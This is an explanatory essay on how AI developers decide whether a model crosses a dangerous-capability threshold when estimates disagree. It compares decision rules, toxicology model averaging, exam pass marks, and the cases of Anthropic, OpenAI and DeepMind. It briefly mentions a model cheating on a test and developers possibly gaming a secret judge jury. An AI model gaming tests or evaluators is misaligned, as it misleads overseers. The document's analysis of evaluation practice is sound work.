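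In the uplift example, minimax regret fails the model even when a false pass is only three times as bad as a false fail, whereas the weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05 gave a pass before allowing for sampling noise. The results differ because minimax regret does not use the evaluator's belief that the higher values are unlikely. Leaving out that belief is reasonable if it has no basis, but otherwise it discards useful information.

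The result is less extreme when a wrong verdict is worse the further the true uplift is from the threshold. If the true uplift lies between 0.8 and 3.9, passing the model could be wrong by up to 1.9 units and failing it by up to 1.2. If each unit of error is equally bad in either direction, the model fails. This rule is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range, 2.35, with the threshold. But the true uplift could lie outside the range of the four estimates, so treating 0.8 and 3.9 as limits is a strong assumption.

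Manski also considers dividing a population between treatments when nobody knows which is better. The equivalent for an AI model would be a partial release. If a false pass is three times as bad as a false alarm, giving access to 25% of users limits the regret to 0.75 of that from a full false alarm, whether the model is dangerous or safe. On the same scale, withholding it from everyone risks a regret of 1, and releasing it to everyone risks 3. This works only if harm is proportional to the number of users, so it does little against a danger that needs just one malicious user.

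When the rule is to minimize the largest regret, an irrelevant option can also change the verdict. Suppose releasing a model with monitoring means a loss of 10 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe, and holding it back means a loss of 4 if it is dangerous and 5 if it is safe. The largest regret is 6 for releasing the model and 5 for holding it, so the developer holds it. Now add a third option, releasing it without monitoring, which means a loss of 30 if the model is dangerous and a gain of 3 if it is safe. The largest regret for holding the model rises to 8, the difference between a loss of 5 and a gain of 3. The largest regret for releasing it with monitoring is still 6, so the developer now releases it. A developer could therefore get a release by listing an option that nobody would choose. The evaluator should fix the options, like the limits of the range, before seeing the results.

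### How toxicologists combine dose estimates

Regulators of chemicals have faced a similar problem for decades. They give groups of animals different doses, fit a curve to the share that fall ill, and estimate the benchmark dose, which is the dose that raises the risk by a set amount. This is commonly 1%, 5% or 10%, according to *Properties of Model-Averaged BMDLs*. They use a lower confidence bound on the benchmark dose as a starting point for setting safe exposure levels. A lower value means a more dangerous chemical, so the lowest bound corresponds to the maximum in the uplift example.

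Different curves can fit the same animal data and give different bounds. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2012 *Benchmark dose guidance* works through an experiment with four groups of 45 to 50 animals. Of seven curves, two fit too poorly to use and three were the same curve under different names, which left three distinct results. The last column is the AIC, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

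| Curve | Benchmark dose | Lower bound | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 7.3 | 5.2 | 173.6 |
| Multistage, gamma and Weibull | 9.2 | 6.9 | 174.9 |
| Log-probit | 6.4 | 1.7 | 175.3 |

If the lower bounds are close enough, EPA recommends the curve with the lowest AIC. Otherwise the result depends partly on the choice of curve, and the analyst may take the lowest bound as a reasonable cautious estimate. In the example the bounds differ fourfold, so 1.7 is the preferred value for risk assessment under the guidance, even though the log-logistic curve, which gives 5.2, fits better.

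The 2012 guidance leaves "sufficiently close" to judgement. According to EPA's *Model Recommendations and Decision Logic*, the agency's software by default treats bounds within a factor of three as close. (One paragraph of that page states the rule backwards, but its list of criteria agrees with the guidance.) With any such cutoff, a small change in one bound can make the result jump. If the bound from the log-probit curve, the least certain one, had been 2.2, the rule would have selected 2.2. At 2.4, the three bounds would have been within a factor of three, and the rule would have selected 5.2.

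Before applying the lowest-bound rule, analysts reject curves that fit badly, especially at low doses. This screening can't show which curve is right when every dose tested causes a large effect, because the data then provide little information about lower doses. EPA warns that in such cases a sufficiently flexible curve could put the benchmark dose almost anywhere below the lowest dose tested. The best remedy is to test lower doses, much as evaluators need longer tasks to measure the time horizons of strong models.

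*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis et al., 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, recommends Bayesian model averaging across dose-response curves. By default, every curve starts with the same probability, and the data then increase the probability of curves that fit well. The analyst combines the curves' distributions for the benchmark dose, weighted by these probabilities, and takes the lower bound from the combined distribution. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026) also supports Bayesian methods for this purpose.

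Averaging the distributions is different from averaging the bounds. EPA warns that an average of 95% lower bounds is no longer a 95% lower bound. We can estimate the difference from its example, using AIC-based weights and treating each curve's uncertainty as normal on a log scale. Suppose a chemical passes only if its lower bound is at least 4.

| Rule | Lower bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Curve with the lowest AIC | 5.2 | pass |
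| Weighted average of the three bounds | 4.9 | pass |
| Bound from the combined distribution | about 3.5 | fail |
| Lowest of the three bounds | 1.7 | fail |

In this rough calculation, the true benchmark dose has a 9% chance of being below the average of 4.9, compared with 5% for a proper bound. The average obscures the log-probit curve's large uncertainty, which the combined distribution preserves.

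Averaging is also sensitive to duplicates. The multistage, gamma and Weibull models give the same curve, which gets an AIC-based weight of 27% if it counts once, but 52% if it counts once for each model. More and colleagues want the set of curves to be as diverse as possible and see no need to keep adding similar ones. An AI evaluator who averages over analyses likewise needs a diverse set rather than many similar ones.

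More and colleagues also allow something like an undetermined verdict. They advise analysts to consider alternatives to the lower bound if no curve fits well, if the upper bound is more than 50 times the lower bound, or if the best estimate is more than 20 times the lower bound. They acknowledge that these cutoffs have no theoretical basis and that nobody has tested them systematically. They also advise against adjusting the analysis after the fact to get a narrower interval. An analyst who doesn't use the lower bound must document the reason and still report the whole interval.

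More and colleagues don't always take the lowest bound when a chemical has several effects. For example, enzymes in the blood and dead tissue in the liver can both be signs of liver damage. If the enzyme measurements are noisy, their lower bound may be lower only because their interval is wider. In that case, they would use the bound based on the tissue. The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluation in which the most alarming estimate comes from the noisiest test, but only if a more precise test measures the same danger.

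Model averaging would suit disagreements over the shape of METR's time-horizon curve, where every candidate curve is fitted to the same successes and failures. It wouldn't resolve the dispute over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because each scoring rule produces a different dataset.

### How examiners set pass marks

Examiners have the reverse problem, because they know the candidate's score but disagree about the threshold. In the Angoff method, judges estimate the probability that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly, and the sum of these probabilities is the pass mark. In the borderline-group method, teachers identify students whose competence is doubtful, and the median score of that group is the pass mark. In the contrasting-groups method, teachers sort students into competent and not competent, and examiners choose the score that best separates the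 two groups.

Richard Jaeger reviewed comparisons of methods for setting pass marks in 1989 and found that they often gave different marks for the same test. He advised examiners to use several methods and consider all the results, along with non-statistical factors, before choosing a mark. This approach shows the disagreement but gives no formula for resolving it. Later work, including Michael Kane's, treats a pass mark as a policy decision that examiners must justify, because there is no true value to check it against.

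Willem Hofstee proposed a formula in 1983. Judges state the lowest and highest pass marks they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. Suppose the pass marks are 50 and 65, and the failure rates are 5% and 25%. The examiner draws a straight line from a mark of 50 with a 25% failure rate to a mark of 65 with a 5% failure rate, and finds where it crosses the curve showing the percentage of candidates who actually scored below each mark. If 15% of candidates scored below 57.5, the line crosses the curve at that mark, which becomes the pass mark.

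Hofstee's method would be a poor way to set a safety threshold. A school may have good reasons not to fail half of its students, but a dangerous capability doesn't become safer because many models have it. Jaeger's advice applies better, since setting a safety threshold also involves judgement. Two panels might set the uplift threshold at 1.5 and 2.5, and the estimate of 2.2 would pass or fail depending on the panel. An evaluator who combines several estimates but treats the threshold as exact ignores this disagreement about the threshold.

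### A jury of AI evaluators

The AILuminate safety test, from the non-profit AI benchmark developer MLCommons, includes a rule for combining judgements from several AI models. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which sends a chatbot prompts designed to elicit harmful answers in 12 categories. The models then judge whether each answer is unsafe. MLCommons used several models partly because a single one might favour systems from its own developer.

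The designers chose the rule for combining judgements that gave the most repeatable scores and the lowest rate of false-safe results, meaning unsafe answers that the jury calls safe. They didn't publish the rule, but a hypothetical jury shows why the choice matters. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| The jury calls an answer unsafe if | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
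|---|---|---|
| any evaluator flags it | 0.8% | 14% |
| at least two flag it | 10% | 0.7% |
| all three flag it | 49% | 0.01% |

The first rule is equivalent to taking the maximum. If 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, the jury flags about 15%, and nearly all of the flagged answers are harmless. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their jury has a high false-unsafe rate and that evaluator errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. The resulting error band can span several grades.

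They expect the grading system to cancel much of this error. Except for the top grade, AILuminate's grades depend on a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers divided by that of a reference system, and the jury's bias affects both rates. But false flags still change the ratio. Suppose 6% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, compared with 2% of the reference system's. The ratio is 3, and the grade is "Poor". If the jury catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the measured rates are 7.9% and 4.0%. The ratio falls to 2, and the grade improves to "Fair". A jury designed to avoid calling unsafe answers safe can therefore lead to a more lenient grade for a dangerous chatbot.

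The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1% unsafe answers and has no reference system to offset the error. The same jury would judge 2% of a perfectly safe chatbot's answers unsafe, so the chatbot would miss this grade.

MLCommons keeps its combination rule and the identity of its evaluators secret so that developers can't use the jury as a filter to get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a different rule would have changed a grade. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) want developers who have to meet several thresholds to be more open, starting by declaring in advance the function that combines the measures. Developers would also carry the measures' uncertainty through the calculation, check how the measures are correlated, report a worst-case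 analysis and justify which threshold takes priority if they conflict. Lee and colleagues leave the choice of function open. A benchmark that needs secrecy could partly meet this demand by depositing its rule with an independent auditor before testing begins.

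## What justifies a decision when estimates fall on both sides?

When the evidence has not settled whether a model crosses a threshold, developers have often applied the stricter safeguard and released the model. That is easy to defend if the safeguard is ready and most users hardly notice it. Deciding that the model passes is harder to defend. In 2026, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

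### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes the model's weights harder to steal.

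Anthropic explained that its policy required the stricter standard if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under that wording, anyone who wants a model to pass must show that it is far enough below the threshold.

In July 2025 OpenAI faced a similar choice over ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. A model counts as "High" in biology under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's system card reported evidence both for and against classifying ChatGPT agent as High.

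| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | above the average human score of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | above the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%), but below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | the highest score so far, but below the median PhD expert (42%) |
| Ten questions needing a thorough literature search | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 |

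The last result probably flatters the new system, because the testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

OpenAI treated the system as High because its predecessors were already close to the threshold, and several small gains can move a model past it even if none of them looks important. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before. If measured uplift rises from 1.7 to 2.1 in four steps of 0.1, and each estimate could be off by 0.3, no single step is distinguishable from noise, but the last model may be well above the first. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the rating as a best practice for the industry.

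OpenAI gave a more formal reason for its first High rating in cybersecurity, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds": solving professional-level hacking puzzles, consistently exploiting real flaws in web applications, and completing a multi-step attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considers excelling at all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests lack the defenders and clutter of a real network. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, which helped OpenAI rule out High capability in them. GPT-5.3-Codex met all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule it out and applied the safeguards.

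Estimates can also fall on both sides of a canary threshold. OpenAI passed GPT-5.2-Codex because it was too inconsistent to warrant a fail, but gave its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, a precautionary fail. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. The test has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI called the two results comparable. If that test decided the matter, a few lucky attempts could have made the difference between a pass and a precautionary fail.

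Treating a model as High is easily confused with finding that it is High. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI stated in the card that it had no definitive evidence of this. The difference would matter to anyone who later used GPT-5.3-Codex as the reference model for a High capability.

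GPT-6 Astra is an unusual case because OpenAI resolved the doubt quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this was a preliminary assessment, and that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that further tests had convinced it that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released the model two days later with stronger protections.

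### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind tries to act before estimates fall on both sides of a critical threshold. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and the company sets an alert threshold below each one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but the company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

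The gap between the two levels has to cover the progress that models make between tests, and it should also cover disagreement between estimators. Suppose a score of 60% corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by 4 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and different analyses of earlier models have differed by up to 10 points. The alert threshold should then be no higher than

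60 − (4 × 3) − 10 = 38%.

A model that scores 45% under one analysis and 52% under another triggers the alert under both, so nobody has to settle which analysis is right before starting work on safeguards.

This calculation assumes steady progress, and a sudden jump could take a model past both the alert level and the critical level between two tests. An alert also only gives the developer more time, because the developer must still use the same imperfect estimators to decide when the model has reached the critical level.

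### Precaution and proportionality

The argument for precaution is strongest when a developer can undo a false alarm but not a false pass. Anthropic said it could return Opus 4 to its earlier protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Nobody can recover stolen weights or undo an attack. The cost-ratio rule already allows for one mistake being worse than the other, but irreversibility is a further reason to wait. If better evidence will arrive in a few months, applying the safeguard now lets the developer decide then whether to keep it.

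Early activation also gives the developer practice. Anthropic wanted to find and fix problems with its protections before it needed them, and it later credited the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers.

In practice, a precautionary rating is harder to reverse than this suggests. A month after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave one of its GPT-5 models the same rating, with almost the same explanation. It was still treating its new models as High in biology in February 2026. Once a stronger model replaces the one whose rating was in doubt, the developer has little reason to settle whether the old rating was right. A developer weighing the downsides of a false alarm should therefore assume that the safeguard may last for years.

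Precaution also needs a limit. Developers can rarely rule out a danger completely, so if any remaining doubt justified a safeguard, almost every new model would need every safeguard. OpenAI's canary thresholds set a limit by specifying which results create enough doubt to act on.

Proportionality is the main argument on the other side. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user may have to review the flagged action, but for developers using the API, the task stops. Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly flags one step in 1,000, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

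Altman made a broader version of this argument in August, when he wrote that it was not "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Defenders of computer systems need strong models, just as attackers do. False alarms can also wear down respect for the rule, because users who are often blocked needlessly look for ways around the blocks, and a rating that every model receives no longer shows which models are dangerous.

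These costs are real, but a developer that sells access has an interest in stressing them. Measuring them can make its argument more credible. Anthropic, for example, planned to track how often its classifiers blocked legitimate requests. Publishing that rate would let outsiders judge whether a safeguard was out of proportion to the danger.

### Expert judgement and the survey of 16 staff

When a model is too capable for the available tests, evaluators rely on an overall judgement, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. METR's review of an earlier case, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much such a judgement can justify. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's card that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores above which benchmarks could no longer easily rule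 this out. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold based mainly on impressions of its performance on long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the original answers: 11 people thought this unlikely, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

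METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey for stating in its title and opening that Anthropic would use the answers to decide on the stricter safety level, and for placing the key question under a heading that referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". It also objects that Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied danger, and so could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

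The most serious problem was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". All 16 could have put the chance at 30% and the result would have looked the same. thezvi argues that even a 10% chance should be enough to fail the model. Under the cost-ratio rule, that is correct if a false pass is nine times as bad as a false alarm. An answer of "below 50%" justifies a pass only if a false pass is no worse than a false alarm, which hardly anyone believes about this danger. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage.

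METR also questioned whether the survey covered the right ability. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without any model replacing a researcher. METR therefore recorded that it was uncertain about the step in Anthropic's argument from "cannot fully automate research" to "the risk is low".

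Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It based this judgment on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. All of METR's estimates of the model's time horizon were short compared with most research projects, although the interval around the highest estimate was wide.

Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision in February. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report to rely on. The pass therefore seems to have been correct but poorly justified at the time, so it is weak evidence that a similar survey would give the right answer for a stronger model. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it requested no redactions.

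Anthropic had also made the decision less dependent on the survey. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Anthropic later explained that ruling out the threshold had become more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required such a report and ASL-3 security. Opus 4.6 had both, so a fail would have changed little in practice. This is a better defence of the decision than the survey, but it doesn't apply to the next threshold for biological weapons, where Anthropic also found the model's pass less clear than it would like.

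### Changing the test after seeing the result

Critics accuse Anthropic of reinterpreting its thresholds whenever a model reaches them. thezvi complains that Claude keeps exceeding the scores meant to rule out danger, and that Anthropic then takes surveys and lets its leaders decide based on impressions. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. thezvi still thought it was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3.

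In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 level by the time it reached ASL-3. In a related complaint, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company's policy still had no public definition of ASL-4 in May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Without a public definition, outsiders could not check that conclusion.

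Anthropic replies that tests become less useful over time. It insists that the threshold for automated research was always robust competence over long projects, and that short benchmark tasks were only an early proxy for it. This argument is sound up to a point, since a developer who treated every outdated test as proof of danger would raise many false alarms.

But the reply gives no reason to pass the model in the meantime. GPT-5.3-Codex had also exceeded tests that could only rule a danger out, and OpenAI applied the safeguards. Anthropic likewise explained in 2025 that its policy required the stricter standard for a model until the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Once a model exceeds such tests, that determination has to rest on other evidence, and 16 answers to a coarse question were not enough.

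Timing helps show whether a developer revised a test honestly or for convenience. Anthropic promised its sabotage reports before it tested Opus 4.6, so the result cannot have influenced the promise. But it published the new threshold of 1.8 critical failures in its virology trial together with the results for Opus 4.6. Although the change didn't affect that model's verdict, outsiders could not check when Anthropic had chosen the number. Developers could avoid suspicion by publishing a replacement test while current models are still well below the old test's limit.

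### Graded and temporary safeguards

A single cut-off can trigger every safeguard at an uplift of 2.03 and none at 1.97. Developers have begun to soften this jump by restricting some uses or users instead of the whole model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at hacking, instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore gets a worse answer but can still use the service. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of its biology classifiers, but it still monitors them and can withdraw the exemption.

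Graded safeguards reduce the harm from choosing the wrong estimator, but the developer must still choose one. Suppose a developer adds monitoring at an uplift of 1.5, classifiers at 2 and vetted access at 3. The developer would add no safeguard if the estimate were 0.8 or 1.4, classifiers if it were 2.2, and vetted access if it were 3.9. Faced with all four estimates, the developer could start with classifiers, which would cost less than vetted access if the true value is 1.4 and prevent more harm than no safeguard if it is 3.9. But safeguards such as sending requests to a weaker model do nothing against a thief who has the weights, or against risks from the developer's own use of the strongest version.

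A temporary safeguard needs a date for the next decision and a default that applies if nobody decides by then. When the harm from a false pass would be irreversible, the default should be to keep the safeguard until someone makes a positive case for removing it. This also gives the developer, who bears much of the safeguard's burden, a reason to run the tests that could justify removing it.

### What to write down

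Lee and colleagues describe the safety case, a format that suits such decisions. It separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. When estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the argument has to include the rule used to turn them into a verdict. For the same four uplift estimates, a usable record might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.8, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.9, with intervals and the choices behind each |
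| Rule | fail if the probability that uplift exceeds 2 is above 10% |
| Dissent | one of six analysts would discard 3.9 because of a suspected grading error |
| Fallback | classifiers and vetted access during a larger trial |
| Expiry | after 90 days, or when a stronger model is ready |
| Reviewer | an outside statistician with access to the data and freedom to publish |

The record should also state any cautious choices already built into the estimates. When OpenAI compares models with its thresholds, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide a model's ability. GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions on one biology test, so this choice could raise its score by as much as 30 percentage points. Anthropic uses the highest score among the versions of a model it tested during training. Both choices are sensible for ruling out danger,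 but readers who don't know about them can't tell how much safety margin the final verdict includes.

Dissenting answers are most useful when they are reported as first given. Anthropic published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 answers in its system card for Opus 4.6, which allowed outsiders to question how five worrying answers had become none. If it had published only the final count, outsiders would not have seen the disagreement.

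The reviewer should be independent of the people who made the decision. At Anthropic, an internal team criticises the capability report before the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party check each safety case, and that a registry preserve every version. A registry would make it much harder to change a threshold unnoticed.

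### What the law requires

Current rules require developers to explain their thresholds but not to show that a verdict would be the same with a different estimator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its fullest requirements on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

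The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to the record described above. Signatories define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that testers have not drawn out the model's full ability. In their report to the EU's AI Office, they must explain why the risk is acceptable, describe how they reached the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble an expiry date but depend on events rather than the calendar. The public may see only a summary of the report.

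New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it will likewise require large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

A developer could comply with the Californian law and still change its estimator after seeing a result. The law requires the developer to give reasons within 30 days only if it makes a material change to its published framework. If the framework promises only "appropriate evaluations", replacing a benchmark with a staff survey may not count as a change to it. Outsiders would then have to find the switch in the summary that accompanies the model's release.
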